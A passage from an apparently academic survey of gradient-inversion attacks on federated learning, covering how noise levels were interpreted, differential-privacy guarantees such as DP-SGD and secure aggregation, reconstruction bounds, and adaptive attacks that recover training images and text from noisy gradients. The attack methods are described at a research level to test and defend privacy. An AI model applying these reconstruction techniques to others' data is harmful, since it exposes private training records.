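Later researchers interpreted the noise levels differently. Wei and colleagues treat 0.01 as a variance. *Bayesian Framework for Gradient Leakage* (2021) uses Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, which is equivalent to a variance of 0.01. But Ren, Deng and Xie (2021), in *GRNN*, use the same range of numbers, from 0.1 to 0.0001, as standard deviations.

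Whether the 2019 noise levels are standard deviations or variances can change how they compare with a result from *GRNN*. The attack in that paper, which trains a generative network to produce images with the right gradient, recovered images at a standard deviation of 0.01 but failed at 0.1. If the 2019 levels are standard deviations, the GRNN attack succeeded at a noise level that had stopped the original attack. If they are variances, a standard deviation of 0.01 corresponds to the weakest noise in the 2019 table, which hadn't stopped the original attack either.

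Zhu and colleagues probably mean variance, because they use the word repeatedly when they describe the experiment. If so, the standard deviation of 0.03 in the handwritten-character result corresponds to a variance of 0.0009, very close to the 2019 level of 0.001. Accuracy also fell by similar amounts, four points and three respectively, but the tasks are too different for this to confirm that they meant variance.

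### Noise and the width of a layer

Even with the units settled, the same noise level can have different effects, and the single-neuron example shows why. In that example, dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient, δ = −0.3, gave the exact input. Suppose the participant adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each entry and, to keep the arithmetic simple, the attacker knows δ. Dividing by δ now magnifies the noise too, so the result is the input plus a typical error of 0.1/0.3, or about 0.33. For values between 0 and 1, that is a PSNR of about 9.5 dB, a very poor reconstruction.

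Now suppose the noise on each entry stays the same, but the layer has 1,000 neurons, each with a δ of 0.3 or −0.3. They all receive the same input, so the attacker gets 1,000 estimates of it with independent errors. Averaging them divides the typical error by √1,000, or about 32. This leaves an error of about 0.01 and a PSNR of about 39.5 dB, which is a nearly perfect reconstruction.

More generally, if the noise has standard deviation σ and the attacker weights the neurons in the best way, the typical error is

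σ / √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₘ²),

where m is the number of neurons. A wider layer helps the attacker only if the sum grows. If ReLU leaves half of the 1,000 neurons inactive, their δ is zero and the error rises to about 0.015. If all 1,000 values of δ are 32 times smaller, the error is back at 0.33. And if training has shrunk them a hundredfold, to 0.003, the error is about 1, as large as the whole range of pixel values. A real attacker would also have to estimate the δ values from noisy bias gradients, so these errors are the best an attacker could hope for without a prior.

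*Understanding Deep Gradient Leakage via Inversion Influence Functions* extends this calculation to deep networks, assuming small noise and a perfect attacker. Let J be a matrix that records how much each gradient entry changes when each input value changes. For Gaussian noise with variance σ², the expected squared error, added up over all input values, is approximately

σ² (1/λ₁ + 1/λ₂ + … + 1/λ_d),

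where d is the number of input values and the λs are the eigenvalues of JJᵀ. Each λ measures how strongly the gradient responds when the input changes in one particular direction. In the layer with 1,000 neurons, every λ is 1,000 × 0.3² = 90. The squared error per input value is therefore 0.01/90, and its square root is again about 0.01.

In deep networks the λs are very unequal. In a small convolutional network, the smallest were around 0.01 and the largest at least 1. The same noise therefore causes at least 100 times more squared error in some directions than in others, so it can blur some features of an image while leaving others clear.

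The effect of noise also varies from image to image. *Understanding Deep Gradient Leakage via Inversion Influence Functions* added Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.001 to gradients from a trained digit classifier. The average error suggested reasonable privacy, but many digits were much easier to recover than average, and some classes had clearly less protection than others. The 2019 test gave a yes or no based on a few displayed images, which can't show this variation.

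With the same noise, the attack's success also depended on the network's initial weights. It recovered images best when the weights came from a uniform distribution between −0.5 and 0.5, and worst when they were set by Kaiming or Xavier, two standard methods that adjust the weights to the size of each layer. The test was small, with ten images and three attacks on each. The code released with the 2019 attack draws its weights from the same uniform distribution. If the 2019 noise test did too, an ordinary network might have needed less noise to stop the original attack.

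### Noise and the number of parameters

Noise affects training differently, because training uses the whole gradient. ResNet-56, the type of network that Zhu and colleagues attacked, has about 850,000 parameters. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each entry of the gradient produces a noise vector with a length of about 0.1 × √850,000, or 92. If the true gradient has a length of 1, the noise is about 92 times as long, and the noisy gradient is almost at right angles to the true one.

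Training can still make progress, because noise from different steps partly cancels while the gradient keeps pushing in roughly the same direction. If the gradient stayed the same for T steps, it would move the parameters a distance proportional to T, and the noise would move them a distance proportional to 92√T, so the two would be equal after about 8,500 steps. With 100 participants adding independent noise, this would take 85 steps. A single participant using a standard deviation of 0.01 would also need 85, so misreading the variance as a standard deviation changes the estimate by a factor of 100. These numbers are rough because real gradients change direction during training, but they show that noise that looks small next to a single parameter can overwhelm training.

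The attacker's task is easier because the gradient contains many noisy entries for each number to be recovered. A CIFAR photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers, and the gradient has about 277 entries for each of them. Noise can therefore ruin training before it hides the image. The effect on training is smaller in smaller networks. With 20,000 parameters, which is closer to the size of the census network, the same noise has a length of only about 14. This probably helps explain why noise reduced that network's accuracy so little.

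Gradients tend to shrink during training, as Wei and colleagues also observe. Participants who choose a noise level by trial and error at the start may therefore find it too strong later, unless they reduce the noise during training or clip the gradient to limit its length.

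## What calibrated noise guarantees and ad hoc noise does not

Zhu and colleagues treated a noise level as safe if it stopped their own attack. Relying on that test means assuming that nobody will find a better attack, and *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (2024) describes defending against attacks one at a time as "endless and ad hoc". With calibrated noise, participants limit how much one example or one person can affect what they send, then scale the noise to that limit. This makes it possible to prove an upper bound on the success of any attack, including attacks not yet invented.

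### Differential privacy for an example or a person

Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, give the standard definition. A randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets d and d′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ.

The output could be one noisy gradient, all the gradients from a training run, or the finished model. Swapping d and d′ gives the same limit in the other direction. If ε is 0.1, adding or removing a record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 1.11. The maximum factor is 2.7 when ε is 1 and almost 3,000 when ε is 8. The term δ allows for rare outcomes that break the limit. Abadi and colleagues prefer δ to be smaller than one divided by the number of records.

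Suppose an attacker knows every other record in a dataset and wants to find out whether one particular record is also in it. If both answers are equally likely beforehand and δ is negligible, the attacker is right with probability at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1). This limit is 52% at ε = 0.1, 73% at 1, 88% at 2 and more than 99.9% at 8. It applies to any computation the attacker runs on the output, so a better search algorithm cannot exceed it.

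The record can be one example or one person. Suppose someone has 50 photographs in the training data, each with an epsilon of 0.1. Removing them one at a time can change a probability by a factor of e^0.1 at each step, or e^5 (about 148) in total, so the person's epsilon is 5. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) warns that example-level privacy may not prevent leaks when one person's examples have features in common, as 50 photographs of the same face would.

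Developers cut text documents into pieces for training, and *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) points out that the same epsilon offers substantially different privacy for pieces of length 32 and 128. A document of length 1,280 becomes 40 examples at the shorter length and ten at the longer. For phones, protecting the whole person is usually more natural than protecting each example, since everything a phone sends in a round comes from one user.

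### Clipping, noise and counting

To calibrate noise, one needs to know the sensitivity of the quantity being released, which is the most that a single record can change it. If a hospital publishes the number of patients with a disease, one patient changes the count by at most 1. Abadi and colleagues cite a standard result for Gaussian noise whose standard deviation is σ times the sensitivity. A single release is (ε, δ)-differentially private if ε is below 1 and

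δ ≥ 0.8 × exp(−(σε)²/2).

For an ε of 0.5 and a δ of 0.00001, σ has to be about 9.5. The published count will then typically be off by up to about ten patients, which matters little in a hospital with thousands of cases.

A trained network is harder to protect this way. Nobody has a useful estimate of how much one example can change the final parameters, and noise scaled to the worst case would ruin the model. DP-SGD, the method of Abadi and colleagues, therefore limits each example's influence at every training step:

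1. Form a batch by including each of the N training examples independently with probability q.
2. Compute a separate gradient g for each example in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient to length C by replacing g with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C). Gradients shorter than C stay as they are.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation Cσ to every entry, and divide by the expected batch size, qN.
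5. Update the parameters with the result, and repeat for T steps.
6. Calculate the total epsilon from q, σ, T and δ.

In this method, the noise has a standard deviation of σ times the clipping threshold C. A privacy proof needs each example's gradient to be clipped separately, because otherwise a single very large gradient could dominate the average. Developers who clip gradients only to keep training stable can usually clip the batch average instead.

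Clipping alone does not protect the input. The single neuron from the earlier example had the gradient (−0.06, −0.24, −0.15, −0.3), with a length of about 0.42. Clipping it to a length of 0.1 shrinks all four entries by the same factor, to about a quarter of their size, so dividing the first three by the last still gives the exact input, (0.2, 0.8, 0.5). The protection comes from adding noise, and the clipping limit determines how much noise is enough.

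Each training step reveals a little more about the data, so epsilon has to cover all T steps. For suitable settings, it grows roughly in proportion to q√T/σ, where q is the fraction of examples sampled at each step and σ is the noise multiplier. Training for four times as many steps therefore roughly doubles epsilon, unless σ doubles too. Smaller batches lower epsilon because each example is used in fewer steps, and the other steps reveal nothing about it.

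The calculated total epsilon is an upper limit on the leak, so a better proof can lower it without any change to the noise. Abadi and colleagues give an example with batches of 1% of the data, a σ of 4, 10,000 steps and a δ of 0.00001. The best earlier method of adding up the steps gave an epsilon of 9.34, and theirs gave 1.26 for the same training.

### Why the 2019 noise has no epsilon

Zhu and colleagues used Gaussian noise, as DP-SGD does, but they did not clip the gradients or count the rounds over which an attacker could collect them.

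To see why clipping matters, suppose a participant sends the gradient of one image with noise of standard deviation 0.1 on every entry. To check whether a candidate image is the right one, an attacker computes its gradient and measures how far the noisy gradient extends in that direction. The noise in any single direction has a standard deviation of 0.1, however many parameters the model has. If the candidate's gradient has length 1, its presence shifts the measurement by ten standard deviations. With a threshold halfway between the two expected values, the attacker will distinguish this image's gradient from pure noise with about three errors in ten million attempts. Noise strong enough to overwhelm training can therefore still fail to stop an attacker from confirming a candidate image.

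If the gradient had length 0.1 instead, its presence would shift the measurement by only one standard deviation, and the attacker would be right about 69% of the time. The same noise therefore protects some examples well and others hardly at all. Abadi and colleagues clip gradients because there is "no a priori bound" on their length, and without a bound no finite epsilon covers every possible example. Examples that the model gets badly wrong tend to have long gradients, so unusual records would probably have the least protection.

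Clipping would have made the same noise calibrated. If a participant clips the gradient to a norm of 0.01 and then adds noise with standard deviation 0.1, the noise multiplier σ is 10, and a single release has an epsilon of about 0.48 at a δ of 0.00001. This guarantee does not establish whether the model could still learn anything from such a gradient.

The number of rounds matters because an attacker can average noise away. If a participant sends the same gradient 100 times, each time with fresh noise of variance 0.01, the average has noise of variance 0.0001, which is the weakest level in the 2019 test and did not stop the attack. In real training the gradient changes from round to round, but the server has the parameters used in each round, so it can search for one image that fits all the gradients together. The 2019 test gave the attacker only one gradient. Counting the rounds shows how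 much noise is needed to offset the averaging. For 100 rounds on the same data, each gradient needs noise with about ten times the standard deviation to give the same protection as a single release.

### Who adds the noise

Abadi and colleagues assume that whoever trains the model also holds the data. In federated learning, the server may be the attacker, so it matters who adds the noise and when.

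If the server adds the noise, participants send their updates without noise, and the server clips them, sums them and adds noise to the total. This protects participants from each other and from anyone who later obtains the model, but not from the server, which can run gradient inversion on the individual updates it receives.

If each participant adds noise before sending its update, the guarantee also holds against the server. But each update then needs enough noise to hide one person on its own. The standard deviation of the summed noise grows with the square root of the number of participants, so with 100 participants it is ten times what a trusted server would have added.

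Kairouz, Liu and Steinke (2021), in *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, found a way to avoid most of this cost. Each participant adds a small amount of noise, and secure aggregation lets the server see only the sum. With n participants who each clip to length c and add noise with standard deviation s, the noise in the sum has standard deviation √n × s, and

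ε ≈ c / (√n × s).

This epsilon belongs to a variant called concentrated differential privacy. A value of 1 corresponds to an ordinary epsilon of at most about 5.3 when δ is 0.00001. The table shows the noise needed to reach a value of 1 with 100 participants and c = 1.

| Who adds the noise | Standard deviation per participant | Standard deviation in the sum | Protection against the server |
|---|---|---|---|
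| The server | 0 | 1 | None |
| Each participant separately | 1 | 10 | Yes |
| All participants, under secure aggregation | 0.1 | 1 | Yes, if it sees only the sum |

Secure aggregation works with whole numbers, so participants have to round their updates and use a whole-number version of Gaussian noise. Rounding can slightly increase an update's norm, which the proof takes into account. Kairouz and colleagues found that 16 bits per value were enough to nearly match the accuracy achieved when a trusted server adds the noise.

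The n in the formula counts only trustworthy participants. If 75 of the 100 secretly leave out their noise, the epsilon for the other 25 doubles. If only one participant adds noise, that participant's epsilon is 10, because noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is far too weak to hide a single update. A server that could fill a round with fake participants would undo most of the protection.

A hospital with many patients can instead run DP-SGD on its own records, clipping each patient's gradient and adding noise once to the batch total before sending it. This protects each patient against the server, assuming one record per patient, and the noise is small compared with the total of a large batch. A phone can protect individual photographs in the same way, but to protect its owner it has to clip and add noise to the whole update.

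Noise that participants add themselves also works against a malicious server. The server can alter the parameters to make a gradient longer or more revealing, but the participant still clips the gradient to length C before adding noise. Deep Leakage from Gradients adds noise without clipping, so the server could defeat that noise by making the gradients longer.

### From detecting a record to reconstructing it

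Differential privacy limits how well an attacker can tell whether a record is in the data, but membership is often not what needs protecting. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023) point out in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* that membership of a social network is usually public, and the harm comes from recovering someone's private photos or messages. Recovering a photo takes much more information than learning whether it is in the data, so less noise may be enough to prevent it.

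*Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) formally defines robustness to reconstruction. The attacker knows the training algorithm, its output and every training example except one, and has a prior probability for each possible value of the missing example. An algorithm is (η, γ)-reconstruction robust if no attack has a probability greater than γ of guessing the missing example with an error of η or less. The definition does not specify how to measure the error.

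Everything then depends on the baseline k, the attacker's best chance of success without seeing the output. For a licence plate with four unknown digits, k is 1 in 10,000. If training has an epsilon of ε and a δ of zero, the chance of success rises to at most

γ = k × e^ε.

Under ε-differential privacy, including the target's record in the training data makes any outcome at most e^ε times as likely. If an attacker could recover the target's plate with probability at most k without that record, including it raises the limit to at most k·e^ε. For a plate with four unknown digits, k is 0.0001, so the limit is 0.0055 at an ε of 4 and 0.30 at an ε of 8. At 9.2 it reaches about 1 and is no longer useful. If the attacker already knows three of the digits, k is 0.1 and the limit reaches about 1 at an ε of just 2.3.

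DP-SGD needs a different formula, because with Gaussian noise δ is never zero. When every example takes part in every step (q = 1), the result of Balle and colleagues gives a limit of

exp(−max(0, √ln(1/k) − √(T/(2σ²)))²).

The first square root measures how much the attacker has to find out, and the second measures how much the T noisy gradients can reveal. When the second reaches the first, the limit becomes 1.

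Hayes and colleagues obtained a tighter limit by working directly with the probability distributions of the noisy gradients. For q = 1 it simplifies to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(k) + √T/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve is below x. The table applies both formulas to a one-in-a-million guess (k = 0.000001) with σ = 10. The last column gives the ordinary epsilon for a δ of 0.00001.

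| Steps (T) | Limit from Balle and colleagues | Limit from Hayes and colleagues | Epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00012 | 0.00009 | 4.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.056 | 17.9 |
| 2,763 | 1 | 0.69 | 35.5 |

After 1,000 steps, the epsilon is so large that it offers almost no protection against someone checking whether a known record is in the data. Yet an attacker who started with a million equally likely candidates would still fail at least 94% of the time. The older formula guarantees no protection beyond about 2,760 steps, but this is a weakness of the formula, since the tighter one still guarantees that the attack fails at least 31% of the time at that point.

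The table also shows why counting rounds is essential. The noise is the same in every row, but the attacker's best possible chance rises from less than 1 in 10,000 to more than 2 in 3 because training lasts longer.

Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025) extended this approach in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*. They proved that one formula limits how well an attacker can single out a person, guess one fact about them or reconstruct their whole record. They applied it to the state-level data from the 2020 US census, released with an epsilon of 10.6. Under a standard analysis, the output could raise an attacker's success at guessing a personal attribute by more than 99 percentage points. The method of Balle and colleagues lowers this limit to 73 points, and the new formula lowers it to 52. Kulynych and colleagues estimate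 that choosing the noise with their formula can allow about 20% less noise for the same risk.

### An attack that nearly reaches the limit

A proven limit may be far above what any attacker can achieve, so Hayes and colleagues designed an attack to test it. The attacker has a short list of candidates, one of which is the target. At every training step, the attacker subtracts the gradients of all the known examples from the noisy gradient, then multiplies the result entry by entry with each candidate's clipped gradient. The attacker adds up each candidate's products over all steps and chooses the candidate with the highest total. This is the same directional check as before, repeated over the whole training run. If all gradients have length C, the right candidate's total is on average √T/σ standard deviations above zero, which is where that term in the tighter formula comes from.

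With ten candidates, 500 CIFAR-10 images and 100 training steps, the attack's success rate was very close to the tighter limit at epsilons of 1, 10 and 100, so neither the attack nor the proof can be improved much in this setting. Hayes and colleagues also tried the attack on networks with 7,960, 79,600 and 796,000 parameters and found almost no difference, as one would expect if only the noise in the candidate's direction matters.

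They also ran a pixel search like DLG's, which used the noisy gradients from all the steps but no list of candidates. It began to work well only at an epsilon between 100 and 1,000 on MNIST, and between 1,000 and 10,000 on CIFAR-10. When they scored both attacks on picking the right image from a list, the attack that used the list did better by about a factor of ten.

This comparison shows the main weakness of choosing noise by trial and error. Someone testing CIFAR-10 with only the pixel search could conclude that an epsilon of several hundred is safe. That might be true against an attacker with no idea what the image looks like, but it would be badly wrong if the attacker had narrowed the possibilities to ten. The defender usually can't know which attacker to expect.

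Epsilon doesn't fully determine the risk of reconstruction either. Hayes and colleagues used 100 steps (T) and varied the share of examples in each batch (q), adjusting the noise (σ) to keep epsilon at 4 with a δ of 0.00001. The attacker had ten candidates to choose from, so a blind guess would succeed 10% of the time. With 1% of the examples per batch, the attack succeeded about 15% of the time, and the upper limit was about 20%. With 99%, it succeeded about 32% of the time, and the limit was about 35%. The attacker's gain over guessing was more than four times as large with the larger batches. A participant worried mainly about reconstruction should therefore calculate that risk directly from q, σ and T.

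### Limits on the error of a reconstruction

Another way to measure protection is to ask how inaccurate a reconstruction has to be. Guo, Karrer and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning*, proved a lower limit on the mean squared error (MSE). For values between 0 and 1, its simplest form is

MSE ≥ 1 / (4(e^ε − 1)).

The epsilon here comes from Rényi differential privacy of order 2, which limits an average of how much a record changes the probabilities instead of the maximum, so it is not interchangeable with the ordinary epsilon. For DP-SGD with q = 1, it equals T/σ². In the earlier example with σ = 10, epsilon is 1 after 100 steps, and the lower limit on MSE is 0.145, or a PSNR of about 8 dB. After 1,000 steps, epsilon is 10 and the limit falls to about 0.00001, or 49 dB, which would permit a nearly perfect copy. The tighter formula of Hayes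 and colleagues still guarantees useful protection at that point.

In an example from Guo and colleagues, an attacker trying to infer an age between 0 and 100 has a typical error of at least about 20 years when epsilon is 2. That could be enough to keep someone's age private, even though an epsilon of 2 offers little protection against an attacker detecting whether a record was in the training data.

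The simple formula applies only to unbiased attackers, whose guesses would average out to the true value if training were repeated many times with fresh noise. Real attackers have no reason to behave this way. If an image's pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an attacker who ignores the gradients and submits a plain grey square gets an MSE of 0.083, well below the supposed minimum of 0.145. The attack of Geiping and colleagues is also biased, because it favours smooth images. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a more general version that allows for bias, but using it requires knowing how strongly the attacker's guess responds to the data.

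Their second method uses Fisher information to estimate how much each example leaks. Among CIFAR-10 images, typical members of a class leaked least, and the images that leaked most were hard even for people to classify. This fits the suspicion that unusual records are the most exposed, even when clipping gives every record the same formal guarantee.

In *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, Bourne and Allison (2026) removed the restriction to unbiased attackers. They divide the attacker's error by the error of the best guess from general knowledge of the data, which avoids the problem with the grey square. A ratio of 1 means that training gave the attacker no help, and a ratio of 0 would permit a perfect copy. Their attacker sees every noisy update and knows all the other records.

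Even with this much access, an attack's average error is guaranteed to be at least a certain fraction of the error of a guess made without seeing any gradients. At an ordinary epsilon of 8, that fraction was between 0.68 and 0.75 on all four image datasets tested. On faces, it was still 0.51 at an epsilon of 16. This is probably the best evidence so far that training with a fairly large epsilon can still prevent accurate reconstruction.

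### What the proofs leave out

All the reconstruction limits depend on what the attacker knew beforehand, because they restrict only what the gradients add to that knowledge. If the attacker already has a blurred copy of a photograph, k may be close to 1, in which case the formulas guarantee nothing. Differential privacy also doesn't hide general patterns. An attacker can learn from a medical model that a certain scan usually indicates cancer, and apply this to a patient whose record was never in the data.

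Most of the limits are also averages over the possible targets. Bourne and Allison say that particular records can be reconstructed more accurately than their figures suggest, and in their experiments the reconstruction error for some records fell below the limit. The guarantee given by epsilon covers every record, but at an epsilon of 8 or 16 it is too weak to reassure someone whose record is unusual.

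The measure of error may also miss the harm. Balle and colleagues give the example of a readable licence plate in an otherwise inaccurate picture. The plate might fill only 1% of the pixels, so an attacker could recover it exactly and the picture could still have a high MSE. They regard the choice of measure and success threshold as a policy question. Bourne and Allison let the analyst measure the error for only part of an image, or use a score designed to match human perception, but someone still has to decide beforehand which details are sensitive.

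The calculation of epsilon also assumes that the software selects each example for each batch independently. Abadi and colleagues acknowledge that they instead shuffled the data and cut it into batches, which is faster but falls outside their proof. Bourne and Allison's result also excludes preprocessing that uses the whole dataset, such as subtracting the average image, because one record can then change the processed versions of the others.

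The proofs can also overestimate what an attacker knows. They allow for an attacker who knows every training example but one, and a server in federated learning doesn't normally know that much. When Hayes and colleagues stopped subtracting the gradients of the other examples, their attack worked almost as well with four of them in the batch, but with 128 it did no better than guessing. Another attack might do better, so this result doesn't guarantee protection, but it suggests that a real server often faces a much harder task than the one in the proofs.

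## Attacks built to work on noisy gradients

Zhu and colleagues tested noise against an attacker who ignored it. Their attack looks for data whose gradient matches the received one exactly. This is the wrong goal when the gradient is noisy, because the real image's gradient differs from the received one by exactly the noise. An attacker who matches the received gradient more closely than that is fitting the noise, which then shows up in the reconstructed image. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can accept an imperfect match and look for a plausible image instead. Defenders should expect such adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, because in federated learning the server usually sends out the training instructions and so knows about any noise they include.

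### The best possible attacker

In *Bayesian Framework for Gradient Leakage*, Balunović and colleagues worked out what the best attacker would do. They describe a defence by p(g|x), the probability that a participant with data x sends the gradient g. With Gaussian noise, this is a bell curve centred on the true gradient of x. The attacker also has a prior p(x), the probability of each x before seeing any gradient, which is higher for a photograph than for random speckle. If the attacker succeeds by guessing within a very small distance of the original, the best guess is approximately the x that maximises

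log p(g|x) + log p(x).

The first term is higher for images that would explain the gradient, and the second, the prior, is higher for images that are plausible in themselves. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the first term is a constant minus ‖g − g(x)‖²/(2σ²), where g(x) is the gradient of x without noise. More noise gives the gradient less weight relative to the prior. If all images are equally likely, the attack only has to minimise the squared distance, as DLG does. DLG therefore compared gradients in the right way for Gaussian noise, but it had no prior.

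In the single-neuron example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 left a typical error of 0.33 per pixel, or 9.5 dB. Prior knowledge of the image can improve on this. If the attacker knows only that pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, guessing 0.5 every time gives 10.8 dB. Averaging the two estimates, each weighted by the inverse of its squared error, gives an MSE of 1/(9 + 12), or 13.2 dB. If the attacker instead has a similar photograph and can already guess each pixel with a typical error of 0.1, that guess alone gives 20 dB. Adding the gradient raises this only to 20.4 dB, so almost all of the reconstruction's quality comes from what the attacker already knew.

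Balunović and colleagues tested their attack on a small convolutional network with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 (variance 0.01, the level at which the 2019 attack failed). From the gradients of single CIFAR-10 images, their reconstructions averaged 21.9 dB when the network was untrained and 17.9 dB after 500 training steps. An attack using squared distance and the same smoothness prior did about as well, as the theory predicts, averaging 21.8 dB and 18.6 dB. Both attacks needed careful tuning, and the team tried about 500 combinations of settings for each.

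Knowing the defence helped the attacker more when the defence was less familiar. In one test, the participant set a random half of the gradient entries to zero before adding Gaussian noise. On the untrained network, an attack that accounted for this defence reached 20.7 dB. An attack using squared distance reached only 16.6 dB because it treats the deleted entries as real measurements.

The team also broke three defences that use other tricks, again on gradients of single CIFAR-10 images:

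- Soteria alters the gradient of one layer so as to spoil the reconstruction. The attacker can leave that layer out and match the rest. An attacker who doesn't know which layer it is can try each in turn.
- ATS distorts the training images with transformations chosen to make inversion hard. It worked later in training, but in the first rounds the existing attack of Geiping and colleagues still recovered large parts of the images.
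- PRECODE adds a random layer near the end of the network. In a fully connected network, the first layer's gradient still gives the input by division, and the reconstructions were essentially perfect, at more than 150 dB.

Earlier tests had found that all three defenses stopped existing attacks. In each case the gradients still contained information about the training data, but either the attacks did not use it or the testers ran them too late in training.

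### Training a network to undo the noise

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning To Invert*, found a way to adapt an attack to a defence without working out a formula for the defence. The attacker takes images similar to the victim's, computes their gradients on the shared model and applies the victim's defence to those gradients. The attacker then trains a second network to turn the defended gradients back into the original images, and runs it on the victim's gradient. The network learns from the examples both what the noise does and what the images usually look like.

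For the main tests, the attacker had the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and the victims' images came from the separate test set. Training the second network took about an hour and a half. An attacker would need to repeat the training for a later round because the shared model changes, but one round can be enough to recover an image.

The table shows the average MSE over 1,000 images, with each gradient computed from a single image. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, pruning removed the smallest 99% of gradient entries, and sign compression kept only the sign of each entry. One of the two older attacks is by Geiping and colleagues, and the other uses a generative network as its prior. Wu and colleagues adapted both to the defences.

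| Network | Attack | No defence | Noise | Pruning | Signs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Geiping and colleagues | 0.022 | 0.150 | 0.138 | 0.116 |
| LeNet | Generative prior | 0.001 | 0.124 | 0.043 | 0.091 |
| LeNet | Learning to Invert | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.029 | 0.014 |
| ResNet20 | Geiping and colleagues | 0.120 | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.154 |
| ResNet20 | Generative prior | 0.062 | 0.233 | 0.238 | 0.099 |
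| ResNet20 | Learning to Invert | 0.018 | 0.021 | 0.023 | 0.013 |

Pixel values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so guessing the average colour for every image would give an MSE of about 0.06. With noise added to the gradients, both older attacks had a higher MSE than that on both networks. Someone testing the defence with either attack would have concluded that it worked. The trained network's MSE of 0.012 on LeNet corresponds to a typical error of 11% of the brightness range.

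MSE somewhat favours this attack, because a network trained to minimise MSE learns to return a blurred average of all the images that fit the gradient, which scores well even when details are missing. But the attack also did better on SSIM, the structural similarity score. With noise on LeNet, it scored 0.64, against 0.15 and 0.07 for the older attacks. On ResNet20 it scored 0.38, and the pictures showed only part of the object.

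With batches of four images, noise raised the MSE on LeNet from 0.015 to 0.026. On ResNet20 the MSE was almost the same with noise (0.039) as without it (0.038), so the limit there was probably the attack itself. Wu and colleagues did not test larger batches.

They call this noise differentially private, but they define the defence as adding noise without clipping. The noise is therefore ad hoc, and the results don't show that an attack can beat a proven privacy guarantee.

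### Text under weak noise

For text, Wu and colleagues compared their method with TAG, an older attack that adjusts dummy text until its gradient matches the real one. They tested both attacks on BERT, trained to classify short sentences, and on a small language model trained on passages of 16 tokens (words or parts of words). Both models had frozen embedding layers, so the gradient did not directly reveal which words were present. The table shows the share of tokens each attack put in the right place.

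| Defence | BERT: TAG | BERT: Learning to Invert | Language model: TAG | Language model: Learning to Invert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 61.9% | 74.1% | 89.6% |
| Noise | 5.1% | 54.0% | 64.3% | 82.5% |
| Pruning | 5.7% | 58.9% | 34.3% | 70.8% |
| Signs only | 1.6% | 63.9% | 100% | 71.2% |

Wu and colleagues checked TAG's perfect score because it looked suspicious. They concluded that their version of TAG, adapted to gradient signs, happened to suit that model better than the ordinary version did. A small change in how an attack compares gradients can therefore improve a mediocre result to full recovery of the training data.

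The noise in these tests was much weaker than in the image tests. Its standard deviation was 0.001 for BERT (a variance of 0.000001) and 0.01 for the language model (a variance of 0.0001). The larger variance equals the weakest noise level in the 2019 test. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether strong noise would protect text.

### How much similar data the attacker needs

The attack on LeNet worked nearly as well when the attacker had 5,000 images like the victim's as it did with 50,000. With only 500, it still beat both older attacks whenever the participant used a defence.

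The classes of the attacker's images mattered more than the number of images. Wu and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into two halves with different classes, trained the shared model on one half and gave the attacker images from the other. The attack did very badly without any images from the shared model's classes, but adding just 250 of them was enough for it to beat the older attacks again.

As a partial substitute for the missing images, they also measured how strongly coarse and fine patterns appear in the attacker's images and generated artificial images with the same statistics. Training on these as well brought the MSE under noise to 0.029, compared with 0.012 when the attacker had the right kind of data. For text, word frequencies alone were sometimes enough. A network trained on random strings of words recovered 90.3% of the language model's tokens under noise, more than a network trained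 on real text did, but it recovered only 38.0% on BERT.

A defender therefore can't rely on the data being private, because public images or word counts may be similar enough for the attack to work. Unusual data, such as scans from a rare type of machine, might be harder to attack this way.

### Removing noise with a diffusion model

A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images. It can also create images by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. *Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the received gradient to steer this process. At each step, the model predicts the finished image. The attacker computes that image's gradient, compares it with the received one, and shifts the image to bring the two closer. The attacker mixes this shift with the model's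 own random step to keep the result close to the natural images the model has learned to generate.

The attack recovered 256 × 256 pixel images of faces using a diffusion model that other researchers had trained on a different collection of faces. The gradients came from a small convolutional network and a single image. Without noise, the reconstructions scored 41.1 dB.

| Noise variance | Standard deviation | PSNR, Gaussian noise | PSNR, Laplacian noise |
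|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 28.0 dB | 27.9 dB |
| 0.001 | 0.03 | 24.1 dB | 24.2 dB |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 15.0 dB | 15.2 dB |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 9.0 dB | 8.6 dB |

As in 2019, the type of noise made little difference. At a noise variance of 0.01, DLG reached 6.6 dB on the same task, the attack of Geiping and colleagues reached 11.3 dB, and GGL, the best of the older attacks, reached 13.9 dB. The comparison with DLG overstates how well the diffusion model handles noise, because DLG reached only 13.2 dB on this task even without noise.

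The scores in the table are also the best that the attack reached at any point. Image quality rose and then fell as the search began to fit the noise. Meng and colleagues could find the peak because they had the original image. A real attacker would have to guess when to stop, perhaps by practising on public faces with the same amount of noise.

The choice of network also made a large difference. On a ResNet18, the attack scored only 10.8 dB on faces even without noise. The noise results come from a different network that was easy to attack.

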